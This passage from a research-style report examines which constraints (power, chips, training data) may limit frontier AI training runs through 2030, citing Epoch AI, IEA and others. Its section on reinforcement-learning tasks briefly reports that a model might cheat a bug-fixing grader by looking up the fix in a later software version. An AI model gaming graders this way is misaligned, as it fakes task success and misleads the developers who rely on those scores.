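| Standard deviation | 0.78 | 0.66 |

The chip ceiling is on average 0.55 higher than the power ceiling. The standard deviation of the difference is √(0.78² + 0.66²) = 1.02, so the average gap is only about half a standard deviation. This gives a probability of about 70% that power limits training runs before chips do.

Adding data and latency under the same assumptions weakens the ranking further. Power then has about a 59% probability of being the lowest of the four ceilings, compared with 23% for chips, 17% for data and less than 1% for latency. The middle of data's range is 17 times higher than the middle of power's, but the range is so wide that data still has a fair chance of being the lowest ceiling.

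The calculation also suggests that Epoch AI's overall estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ is slightly too high. That estimate equals the middle of the power range, but in some cases where power is plentiful, chips or data fall short. The lowest ceiling therefore tends to be lower than any one ceiling considered alone. Its median in this example is about 10²⁹, a difference of six months at fourfold growth a year.

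These assumptions are illustrative, and independence is the least realistic of them. An investment boom would pay for both chip factories and power plants, and longer runs would raise both ceilings. Epoch AI's model therefore includes a correlation of 0.5 between the growth of data-centre power and the growth of chip production. If the two ceilings were correlated at 0.5, the probability that power binds first would be about 77%, because the gap between them would vary less. The lowest ceiling would also tend to be somewhat higher than under independence.

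The ranking applies to 2030 and could be different before then. In late 2026, for example, chips were probably the tighter limit. The ranking also doesn't measure how easily each constraint could be relieved. Epoch AI thought power might be easier to relieve than chip supply, since the energy industry is less concentrated than chipmaking and has expanded on a similar scale before.

### Forecasts since 2024

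A year later, Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in *AI in 2030*. It expected training compute to keep growing four- to fivefold a year, reaching about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, and found no clear obstacle in power, chips, data or latency. It considered investment the largest uncertainty because the chips and data centres for such a run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The 2024 report mostly did not address whether developers would invest that much, so its ceilings show what they could build if they were willing to pay.

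The power figure changed more. *AI in 2030* projected about 10 gigawatts by extending the past growth in the power of the largest runs, 2.1-fold a year. That is more power than in the 2024 report for half as much compute, so each gigawatt supports about a third as much compute. The two figures come from different methods, but shorter runs alone could explain the gap, since a two-month run needs three to four times as much power as a seven-month run for the same compute.

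*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by EPRI and Epoch AI, assumes that chips and data centres will become 33–52% more efficient each year, while training runs will lengthen by only 10–20% a year, compared with 25–50% in the recent past. Growth in power is growth in compute divided by growth in efficiency and run length. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and the other two grow at rates near the middle of their ranges, power grows by 4.5 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15), or about 2.8-fold a year. The largest runs in 2025 drew 100–150 megawatts, and Epoch AI's summary of the paper gives a range of 4–16 gigawatts for 2030.

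This is a forecast of demand and only a limited guide to whether anyone could supply the power. Epoch AI notes that the upper end in particular might not be feasible, and that developers who cannot lengthen their runs might accept slower growth in compute instead of building larger clusters. The middle of the range on a logarithmic scale is 8 gigawatts, the same as the central estimate of supply from 2024. If both were right, power would be close to limiting training runs in 2030.

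Supply may be higher, however. EPRI estimates that US AI data centres had 5 gigawatts of capacity in mid-2025 and could have more than 50 by 2030, compared with the 30 projected in the 2024 report. If one developer could still use 26% of the total for a single run, it would have about 13 gigawatts. But EPRI based its projections partly on chip deliveries and companies' investment plans, which indicate how much power the industry wants rather than whether utilities and developers can build the capacity in time.

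### Has fourfold growth continued?

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). Another Epoch AI page gives a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. But a trend fitted to six years of data could hide a slowdown in the most recent year.

Individual runs show that growth continued at least until mid-2025. EPRI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 20 times as much as GPT-4 two years earlier. Grok 4 followed in July with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Fourfold growth from Llama 3.1 405B would have reached only 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by then, about a third as much.

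Little public information exists about later training runs. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Fourfold annual growth from Llama 3.1 405B would have reached about 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, twice Grok 4's total. A company may well have completed a larger run without anyone outside it knowing the size. Developers often publish so little that Epoch AI has had to infer the compute behind some models from their benchmark scores. Even estimates for Grok 4 differ. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* mentions suggestions that xAI had completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and other estimates closer to 10²⁶.

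OpenAI's GPT-5 illustrates why the largest training runs may stop growing for a while even when no ceiling prevents it. Each earlier GPT generation used roughly 100 times as much compute as the last, but GPT-5, released in 2025, used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. The data analyst Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of the year and that pre-training with 10²⁷ FLOP would probably have occupied about half of them for three months. OpenAI needed those chips to serve users and run experiments, and it could improve its models more cheaply through post-training that taught them to reason. Josh You expected no new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

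OpenAI could have done the larger run, but it would have had to give up too much other work. None of the four ceilings accounts for this kind of limit. The 2024 report assumed that the leading developer would devote about 80% of its computing power to training at the start of a large run. If developers keep most of their chips for other work, actual runs will be well below the ceiling.

By late 2026, a single site had enough hardware for a training run on trend. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to xAI's successor SpaceXAI, had the largest computing capacity of any known data centre, equivalent to 1.5 million H100s according to Epoch AI. At 40% of peak speed and 16-bit precision, it could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about three weeks, or 3 × 10²⁷ in two months. The record was 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and Epoch AI finds that it has doubled every seven months, or a little more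 than tripled each year. However, SpaceXAI shares the site with other companies, including Anthropic, so a single run would probably get only part of the capacity.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks the data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle first, at 1,037 megawatts in November, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946. These figures cover only the computing hardware, and about one in five such estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4. With cooling and other overheads, New Carlisle needs about 1.2 gigawatts, which is already above the bottom of the 1–5 gigawatt range that the 2024 report gave for a single campus in 2030. The largest planned site, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, would need about 2.7 gigawatts when complete in 2028.

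How much training a gigawatt supports depends heavily on the chips. Amazon plans to expand New Carlisle to 1,925 megawatts by 2028, and Epoch AI expects it to have the computing capacity of 1.7 million H100s by then. Colossus 2 already has nearly that much capacity with half the power.

The supply of chips has also grown about as fast as the 2024 report assumed. Its figures of 30–100% more chips a year, with each year's chips 44% faster, imply that the computing power of new chips would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. Since 2024 it has grown 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI says signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The total stock, including older chips, grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

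Training runs have thus been growing faster than the computing capacity they run on. This was possible partly because runs became longer, which contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. If that third is measured on a logarithmic scale, fourfold growth would have been only about 2.5-fold without longer runs. Runs may now have stopped getting longer, in which case developers have to make up the difference by using a larger share of the world's chips.

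Training runs can still grow faster than the world's AI computing capacity. In 2025, a frontier run used about 2.5% of that capacity while it was under way, according to Epoch AI. The 2024 report's best guess was that a single run could use up to 26%. If runs grow fourfold a year and capacity grows 2.5-fold, the share grows 1.6-fold a year and reaches 26% in about five years, in 2030. If runs grow fivefold, the share doubles every year and reaches 26% in early 2029. Once the share reaches that limit, runs of the same length can grow only as fast as capacity.

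## Relief by building more: electric power

How long a shortage lasts depends on the size of the current shortfall, how fast supply grows compared with demand, and how long new supply takes to arrive.

### How long a shortage lasts

Suppose power companies in a region can supply 80% of the electricity that data centres want. Demand grows by 50% a year and supply by 70%, so the share of demand that the companies meet rises by a factor of 1.7 ÷ 1.5 each year. To reach 100%, it has to rise by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.8. Therefore

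years to close the gap = log(1 ÷ 0.8) ÷ log(1.7 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 1.8

Now suppose the companies must wait three years for new turbines and can raise supply by only 30% a year until then.

| Year | Demand met, no wait | Demand met, three-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 91% | 69% |
| 2 | 103% | 60% |
| 3 | 116% | 52% |
| 5 | gap closed | 67% |
| 8 | gap closed | 97% |
| 9 | gap closed | 110% |

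With the three-year wait, closing the gap takes about eight years. The wait lengthens the shortage by more than six years, because demand more than triples in that time while supply only about doubles.

The result is just as sensitive to demand. If demand growth slowed to 20% a year after the third year, the gap would close in about five years instead of eight. A chip shortage can slow demand in this way, because companies that can't buy more chips don't need more electricity to run them.

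The shortfall is the hardest of the three quantities to measure. Requests for grid connections greatly overstate demand. In Texas, large customers, about three quarters of them data centres, had requested 63 gigawatts by December 2024 and more than 230 by January 2026, although the state's record demand was 85. Forecasts are lower but still large. Anthropic expected in 2025 that the US AI sector would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, and the University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of a 47-gigawatt US shortfall in 2028.

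### Lead times

The Texas figures come from *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), a report published in April 2026 by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises its member countries on energy. The report also compiles lead times for the equipment and connections a data centre needs.

| Item | Lead time |
|---|---|
| The data centre itself | 1–2 years |
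| A new chip factory | About 2 years |
| Transformers | 2–3 years on average |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years |
| Grid connection | Up to 5–10 years in many places |

They count new transmission lines as another bottleneck. Permitting new lines and connecting power plants to the grid could take ten years in the United States, according to a 2024 study by IFP, a Washington think tank.

Waits for transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, may be longer in the United States than the IEA's average. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from the New York University research institute DRI, puts US waits at four to five years, up from two to two and a half years before the AI build-out.

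A developer can therefore finish a building and fill it with chips years before the grid connection is ready. Power could also become a tighter limit than memory as the memory shortage eases. Memory makers who started building factories in 2026 could be producing by 2028, but a turbine ordered at the same time would arrive around 2031.

### Why the IEA kept its forecast

In its central forecast, the Base Case, the IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. The 2030 figure equals a constant load of about 108 gigawatts. The forecast is almost the same as the one the IEA published a year earlier.

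Leading data-centre companies planned to spend $715 billion in 2026, 75% more than in 2025. But the IEA's forecast starts from the number of servers that manufacturers expect to ship, rather than from spending or announced projects, because servers use most of the electricity. In the Base Case, annual shipments of AI chips grow only 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030.

When factories cannot make more servers, more spending mostly raises prices. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. Analysts cited by Spencer and Singh estimate that the available high-bandwidth memory is enough for at most 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027, close to the figure already used in the Base Case.

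The forecast still implies that growth will slow sharply. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, but the IEA expects it to triple by 2030, which is only about 25% a year. The more optimistic Lift-Off scenario assumes that people adopt AI faster and companies resolve the bottlenecks. Spencer and Singh now expect Lift-Off to stay closer to the Base Case until 2030, with more room for growth afterwards. In June, *Powering the Digital Economy* (Kauf, 2026) also explained that bottlenecks in both energy and technology were holding back the near-term outlook.

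This doesn't establish that power is the binding constraint. The limit Spencer and Singh quantify for the years to 2027 is memory. They also cite slow grid connections as a reason to doubt faster growth, but they don't estimate how much higher the forecast would be if every data centre could connect immediately.

### Gas turbines beside the data centre

Some developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own power. The largest data centre to have generated most of its power on site is in Tennessee. Its owner installed more than 400 megawatts of gas turbines in 2024 and 2025, and removed some of them once a 150-megawatt grid connection was ready.

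A data centre that never connects to the grid needs many spare turbines. Operators typically want power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. A gas turbine is available only 85–95% of the time because of breakdowns and maintenance.

Suppose a 1-gigawatt data centre has ten 100-megawatt turbines, each available 95% of the time. All ten are available at once only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If turbines fail independently, the owner needs sixteen, or 60% more capacity than the data centre uses, so that fewer than ten are available for only about three minutes a year. Spencer and Singh estimate that developers have to overbuild by 30% to 70%, depending on the size and reliability of the turbines. Even then, a fault in a shared gas pipeline could stop all the turbines at once.

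The spare turbines make on-site power expensive. With turbines available 85% of the time, it costs roughly $180–220 per megawatt-hour, while large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid power. Turbines also respond too slowly to sudden changes in AI load, so developers need batteries as well. One training facility's load jumped from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second, but a typical fast-starting turbine takes about five minutes to reach full output.

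The IEA expects data centres worldwide to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas capacity by 2030. Because developers install more capacity than they need, this would serve only 9 to 20 gigawatts of demand. In the United States, where most of the projects are, on-site power would cover 6 to 13% of the growth in data-centre capacity. It can make a large difference to a developer with an urgent project, but most new capacity will still need the grid.

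### The dispute over severity

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls electricity the most acutely binding constraint on US computing capacity. By contrast, Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a list of its work on the subject, includes a December 2025 article arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. The disagreement depends on four claims.

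**Long waits for power in Northern Virginia are a poor measure of how much power delays the largest training runs.** CSIS reports waits of up to seven years there, in the world's largest data-centre market. Companies want to be in Virginia for its fibre networks and fast connections to users. A training run needs neither, so developers can build training sites wherever power is available sooner. CSIS notes that Louisiana and Mississippi, which had no data centres, have attracted projects of several gigawatts, and that data-centre capacity should more than double in 29 states. The waits in Virginia matter more for services that have to respond quickly to users.

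**The grid has no spare capacity.** On paper, US power plants could generate 172 gigawatts more in 2025 than in 2010. CSIS argues that this figure is misleading because much of the new capacity is wind and solar, which may produce little when demand peaks. It adjusts the figure using ratings from PJM, the largest US grid operator, which count 95% of a nuclear plant's capacity, 84% of a coal plant's and 78% of a gas plant's, but only 34% of an onshore wind farm's and 13% of a solar farm's. By this measure, capacity has stagnated since 2010, and CSIS concludes that every new gigawatt of data centres needs a new gigawatt of dependable generation.

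But the ratings behind this argument describe the hours of highest demand. If a data centre agrees to use less grid power during 100 critical hours a year, the grid can serve it in the other 8,660 with less new capacity. Batteries or backup generators could keep the computers running during the critical hours. Such flexible connections are one of the IEA's main recommendations. A local line or substation may still be too small, but flexible connections weaken the claim that supply must grow one for one with demand.

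Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* also disputes that the United States is short of energy. It argues that the bottleneck is the process of connecting data centres and power plants to the grid. Grid operators first have to study how each project would affect the network, and they have a large backlog. The median wait for power plants was less than 20 months in 2005 and later reached 55 months. If the backlog is the main problem, speeding up the studies would bring more relief than ordering more turbines.

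**CSIS says that the largest cloud companies cannot get enough electricity for the chips they already own.** This is its most important claim, because idle chips are the clearest sign that something other than chips is the binding constraint. But the claim describes 2025, and companies rarely disclose how many chips are idle. By October 2026, TSMC was reporting a shortage of chips even after allowing for power. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the memory shortage supports its account. Some companies may well have had chips they couldn't power while the industry as a whole was short of chips.

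The milder view has its strongest case against the claim that money cannot buy a way around the shortage, because power adds little to the cost of an AI data centre. A data centre costs $40,000–50,000 per kilowatt including its chips, according to Spencer and Singh, while gas turbines cost $1,450–2,500 per kilowatt. Even with 70% overbuilding at the highest price, turbines would add only about a tenth to the cost of the data centre. Electricity is also a small expense. At 70% of full load, a kilowatt of data centre uses about 6.1 megawatt-hours a year. Paying $200 per megawatt-hour instead of $60 would cost an extra $860 a year, or about 2% of what the data centre cost to build.

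*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt US data centre and found that opening a year late would cost more than a doubling of the electricity price. The delay would cost more than $500 million over the data centre's lifetime, or over 5% of its value. In Memphis, xAI accepted much higher running costs to avoid delay, renting portable gas generators instead of waiting for the grid.

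The model supports both sides. It shows that developers can afford expensive power, as Epoch AI's view requires, but also that they lose a great deal when no power is available at any price. Whether they can avoid a shortage by spending more depends on how many turbines, batteries and solar panels suppliers can deliver.

Turbines are scarce. US customers ordered about 54 gigawatts in 2025, and customers elsewhere accounted for nearly 60% of the market, which implies about 130 gigawatts worldwide. The leading manufacturers can make only 50–60 gigawatts a year. A developer that pays more to move up the queue makes another customer wait longer, and total supply doesn't increase until manufacturers expand their factories.

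However, the other customer need not be an AI company. Only about 10% of the US orders were directly for data centres, or roughly 4% of orders worldwide. AI developers could therefore get many more turbines by outbidding utilities and other industries, much as they can outbid phone makers for logic wafers. This would relieve AI's power shortage by making other buyers wait longer, and it would work only if manufacturers would sell earlier delivery slots to the highest bidder.

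Solar power and batteries depend less on turbine makers. US companies installed a record 30 gigawatts of solar in 2024, and CSIS recommends combining solar, storage and gas because solar projects are quick to build. But by PJM's ratings, a gigawatt of dependable supply would take nearly 8 gigawatts of solar without batteries, so solar alone cannot replace the turbines.

### Delayed and completed projects

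Nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of US data-centre capacity planned for 2026 was facing delay or cancellation by the middle of the year, according to NYU DRI, which blames a lack of power equipment. One Ohio utility had stopped connecting new data centres. But US spending on data-centre construction was nearly four times its level a year earlier. The estimate of nearly half also counts a three-month delay the same as a cancellation. Companies announce more than they can build, so some of these projects would have been late even with ample power.

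Satellite images provide a more direct record of on-site gas projects. The IEA tracked 63 power plants with a combined capacity of 50 gigawatts.

| Stage | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Construction not started | Nearly 90% | 75% |
| Site preparation | 1% | 10% |
| Buildings visible | 6% | 11% |
| Completed or nearly so | 5% | 5% |

Over the year, about 7 gigawatts of projects moved beyond the planning stage, but the completed share did not grow. A long wait for turbines would produce roughly this pattern, which is evidence against gas solving the problem within a year or two. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* attributes the slow progress to technical and financial hurdles.

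Data centres have grown faster. The IEA found that the capacity of large AI-focused sites more than tripled in 18 months. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres worldwide had about 30 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Stargate, OpenAI's programme with Oracle and SoftBank, had 0.3 gigawatts in operation in April 2026, out of more than 9 planned by 2029. Six more US sites were under construction.

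IFP's 2024 forecast has also been too pessimistic so far. IFP expected US power generation to grow by only 30 gigawatts by 2030 and warned that most new AI data centres would have to be built abroad if trends continued. But in May 2025 the United States still had almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, according to Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy.

On this evidence, power shortages have delayed many projects without stopping rapid growth. In Genewein and colleagues' terms, power has been a friction for the US industry, not a blocker. *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* (Liu, 2026) reports that research firms at an October industry forum still listed power and the grid among the main obstacles, along with construction speed, immature technology and funding. Power could become a blocker later in the decade. A training run on the 2024 trend would need about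 6 gigawatts in 2030, several times what the largest site has now.

### The United States and China

China, by contrast, had about 3,400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and added 370 gigawatts that year, according to IEA figures that the University of Washington cites. The United States had 1,318 gigawatts. China's addition in that one year was more than twice what the United States had added in about fifteen years. Not all of China's capacity is dependable at peak hours, but the difference is far too large for that to explain it.

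Some US technology executives consider China's power supply a decisive advantage. Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, predicted that China would win the AI race because of its lower energy costs and looser regulation. OpenAI warned of an "electron gap". They may be right about the cost of power, but cheap power is of little use without chips.

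Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows how few chips China has. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to measure the cooling equipment on its roofs. They calculated how much heat the equipment could remove and inferred that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to AI computers. They then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time to work out which chips were probably inside.

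Three of the buildings were operating, with about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Together, these chips have the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. The share is closer to 5% if Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, as another Epoch AI estimate suggests.

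Power cannot explain the gap. If Horinger's three operating buildings use three quarters of its 286 megawatts, the site gets about a third as much computing from each megawatt as Colossus 2. At that efficiency, matching Colossus 2 would take about 3 gigawatts, less than 1% of the generating capacity China added in 2024. It would also take about 1.5 million Ascend 910C chips, but Huawei had sold only 907,000 by the end of March 2026, enough for about 60% of Colossus 2's capacity.

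China as a whole is short of computing power. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts US computing capacity at roughly seven times China's. The gap is wider for new chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Meanwhile, Chinese officials have warned against building too many data centres, and companies have cancelled many projects.

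More electricity would do little for Huawei, because its tightest constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which US export controls prevent it from buying abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026, but expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. If the memory shortage eased, Huawei would still be limited by the performance of its chips. Even with smuggled memory equal to ten times its domestic supply, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028.

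A change in US policy could relieve China's chip shortage much faster than new factories could. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that importing three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028 or 2029. If each chip drew about as much power as an H100, including servers and cooling, they would need about 5 gigawatts in total. China added that much generating capacity about every five days in 2024.

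## Relief by substitution: training data

A shortage can also ease without new supply if people need less of the scarce input or find a replacement. A restaurant that is short of butter can *relieve* the shortage by putting less in each dish, or *bypass* it by switching to dishes that need no butter. If it churns its own butter until it runs out of cream, the shortage has *moved* to cream.

Human-written text is the best-documented case of substitution in AI. Researchers have forecast since 2022 that developers would run out of it, and developers have tried several substitutes.

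### The forecasts that text would run out

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) compared the growth of training sets with the stock of text available for training. Its most urgent forecast was for high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers, code, news, Wikipedia and popular web pages, which has passed some filter for usefulness.

"Will we run out of data?" estimated that digitised books, papers and public code held roughly 1.5 to 7 trillion words, and assumed that these sources would make up 30–50% of high-quality training data, as they did in existing datasets. If the three sources hold 3.6 trillion words and make up 40% of the mix, the total stock of high-quality text is 3.6 ÷ 0.4 = 9 trillion words, the paper's median estimate.

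The largest training set in October 2022 had about 2 trillion words. Training sets were growing by about 69% a year and the stock by 4–5%, so

years left = log(stock ÷ largest training set) ÷ log(growth of training sets ÷ growth of stock)

= log(9 ÷ 2) ÷ log(1.69 ÷ 1.045) ≈ 3.1

This simple version has high-quality text running out in late 2025. The paper's simulations gave median dates in 2024, and Villalobos and colleagues concluded that the supply would probably run out before 2026. For low-quality text, which is far more plentiful, their median dates were 2032 and 2040, depending on how they projected demand.

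Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) revised the forecast in a second paper, also called *Will we run out of data?*. They estimated the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and possible reuse of the same text in training, and expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. According to Epoch AI, the revision moved the projected date for running out of high-quality text from 2024 to 2028.

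The same formula gives a similar answer. The compute used for Llama 3.1 405B implies roughly 16 trillion training tokens. If training sets grow 2.7-fold a year, the rate given in Epoch AI's later *AI in 2030*, they reach 300 trillion tokens in about three years, or mid-2027.

The 2022 stock of 9 trillion words is about 12 trillion tokens, so the estimate had grown 25-fold, but the projected date of running out moved by only about four years. Fortune (2024) attributed the change to techniques that let developers use their data better, sometimes by training on the same sources several times. The 2022 method assumed that usable web text would stay in proportion to books, papers and code, though the paper warned that someone might find better ways to extract good text from bad sources.

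The date also depends on how developers use their compute. Many train smaller models on more text than the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per weight, because small models are cheaper to run. For a fixed amount of compute, raising the ratio tenfold requires about three times (√10) as many tokens, so the data runs out a little over a year sooner. Epoch AI's dates range from 2025 to 2030 depending on this choice.

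### Repeated passes over the same text

A developer with too little text can train on it several times. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) restates a common rule from a 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues that up to four passes are nearly as good as new text, and that the gains then fall quickly. With too many passes, a model overfits, meaning that it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else.

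The rule comes from dense models, which use all their weights on every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token to only a few of their many small sub-networks. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*. They held the total number of training tokens fixed and varied how much of the text was unique, so a model that made eight passes over its data trained on an eighth as much unique text as a model that made one.

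Repeating the text eight times did little harm to the smallest dense models, but the performance of mixtures of experts began to suffer at four passes. At 32 passes, mixtures of experts did worse than dense models, although they did better when trained on unique text. Jha and colleagues found that the choice of sub-network for each token settles early in training, so each sub-network keeps training on the same small part of the data. Randomly switching off parts of the model during training reduced the damage, but no method matched the results of training on unique text. These models had at most 1 billion active weights, so the thresholds may differ for frontier models. The 300 trillion estimate already counts repetition, so it may be too high if these results hold for larger models.

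Models can learn more from the same text when developers use much more compute. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited their training text to 200 million tokens. With standard methods, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. They then penalised large weights about 30 times more strongly than usual, trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that with unlimited compute, standard training would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well.

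One of the larger models had 1.4 billion weights and was trained for eight passes over the text. For the same text, the Chinchilla ratio gives a model with only 10 million weights, trained for one pass, so the first model took more than 1,000 times as much compute (140 × 8).

More chips cannot always supply that compute in time. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that the best result with unlimited compute can require a prohibitive number of training steps, which have to run one after another. A few passes over the same text therefore relieve the shortage with little extra compute, but going much further makes compute the constraint, and then time.

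### Images and video

Developers can also train on other media. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the internet held about 4 trillion images, over a thousand times as many as the largest image dataset. Epoch AI suggests in *AI in 2030* that images, audio and video might enlarge the public stock of data tenfold or more. At 2.7-fold annual growth in training data, a tenfold increase would last a little over two years.

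Like Epoch AI's data ceiling for 2030, this estimate depends on how valuable video is compared with text, which is unknown. A model may learn from video how objects move without learning much about law or programming. When *AI in 2030* appeared, models still did worse than people on visual questions simpler than the text questions they could answer. Other media could plausibly ease the data constraint, but it is unknown by how much.

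### Data written by models

Models can generate enough text for training. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's models were producing around 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. It is less clear what a new model can learn from that text.

The best-known failure of training on generated data comes from an experiment that Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. Genewein and colleagues cite it as evidence that naive training on such data can make models degenerate. Shumailov's team fine-tuned a language model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new training set of the same size, trained the next model on that set, and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original text, performance worsened "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", where higher perplexity means worse predictions of real text. By the ninth generation,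 a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept 10% of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly.

When each model is trained on the previous model's output, rare facts disappear first. If a fact appears in an average of one in every thousand sentences a model generates, a sample of a thousand sentences has a 37% chance of omitting it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If the next model is trained only on a sample that omits the fact, it can't learn the fact or include it in the output used to train later models.

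Developers can avoid this by generating data more selectively. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a training set written entirely by models from a chosen set of source texts. A model with 600 million weights trained on SYNTH could answer questions without further training. The same model trained on web text gave no valid answers until it was trained further, and even then it scored at least ten points lower. Models trained on SYNTH had the highest factual accuracy in their size classes, with 10 to 140 times fewer training tokens. The largest declined to answer 67% of questions about things outside the source texts, compared with 7% for a similar model trained on web text.

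The difference in tokens overstates the saving, because it leaves out the compute used to generate the data and the human text the generating models learned from. The experiment shows that small models can learn efficiently from material prepared by other models, but not that a frontier model can improve by learning from text no better than its own. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) adds that purely generated data often does worse than a mixture with some human text.

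*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) defines a useful measure of relief, the *recovery ratio*:

recovery ratio = (score with generated data − score with repeated data) ÷ (score with unique human data − score with repeated data)

Suppose a model scores 50 after repeated passes over a small dataset and would score 54 with enough unique text. If generated data brings it to 53, the recovery ratio is 75%. The baseline is repeated data because a developer could always repeat the dataset instead of generating more.

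### Tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning trains a model on problems to solve instead of text to imitate. The model attempts a task many times, a program called a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. In a coding task, for example, the model has to fix a bug and the grader runs the software's tests.

A model can generate a large amount of training data from a small amount of human work. Epoch AI reports an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers, from which the model generated trillions of tokens of attempts. However, R1 started from a model that had already learned from a large body of text, so reinforcement learning removed only the need for more text to improve at mathematics and code.

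It also created demand for good tasks. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build tasks for them. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, and developers spend an estimated $2,400 on compute to train on one. A realistic copy of a workplace program such as Slack can cost around $300,000.

A task has to be hard enough to teach the model something, but not so hard that the model always fails. If every attempt receives the same score, the scores don't show which approach was better. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%. At 2%, a model that makes 64 attempts has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, developers may discard the task, so they need a steady supply of harder ones.

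The grader must also be hard to fool. A model asked to fix a bug might look up the solution in a later version of the same software. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to such cheating as the most important sign of quality, and achieving it takes many rounds of revision. One founder said the "number one bottleneck" was maintaining quality while producing more tasks.

### Records of agents' work

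An AI agent leaves a record of each task it attempts, including its actions, the error messages it received and the outcome. Developers can keep the records of successful attempts and train new models to imitate them. Unlike ordinary generated text, these records contain information that didn't come from the model, such as whether the code ran.

Barber and Denain report that developers already use records in this way. One good record is enough for a training example, whereas reinforcement learning needs several attempts with different scores. One founder said that developers behind the frontier are particularly interested in records, because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. But there is little public evidence of how much the method improves a model. The records also cover only tasks that some model has already completed.

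Records of human experts could fill that gap. But simply recording people at work probably gives data too unstructured for current training methods, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, told Transformer that even if every TSMC employee wore a camera and narrated their job, developers would need months of recordings to begin, and the first attempt to use them would fail.

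### Friction or scarce feedback?

Genewein and colleagues expect the data shortage to slow progress but not stop it if progress comes mainly from scaling, because developers can use compute to generate more data. A model can use extra computation to improve its answers, and the next model can learn from the improved answers. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess this way, by searching for better moves than its first guesses and then learning from those moves.

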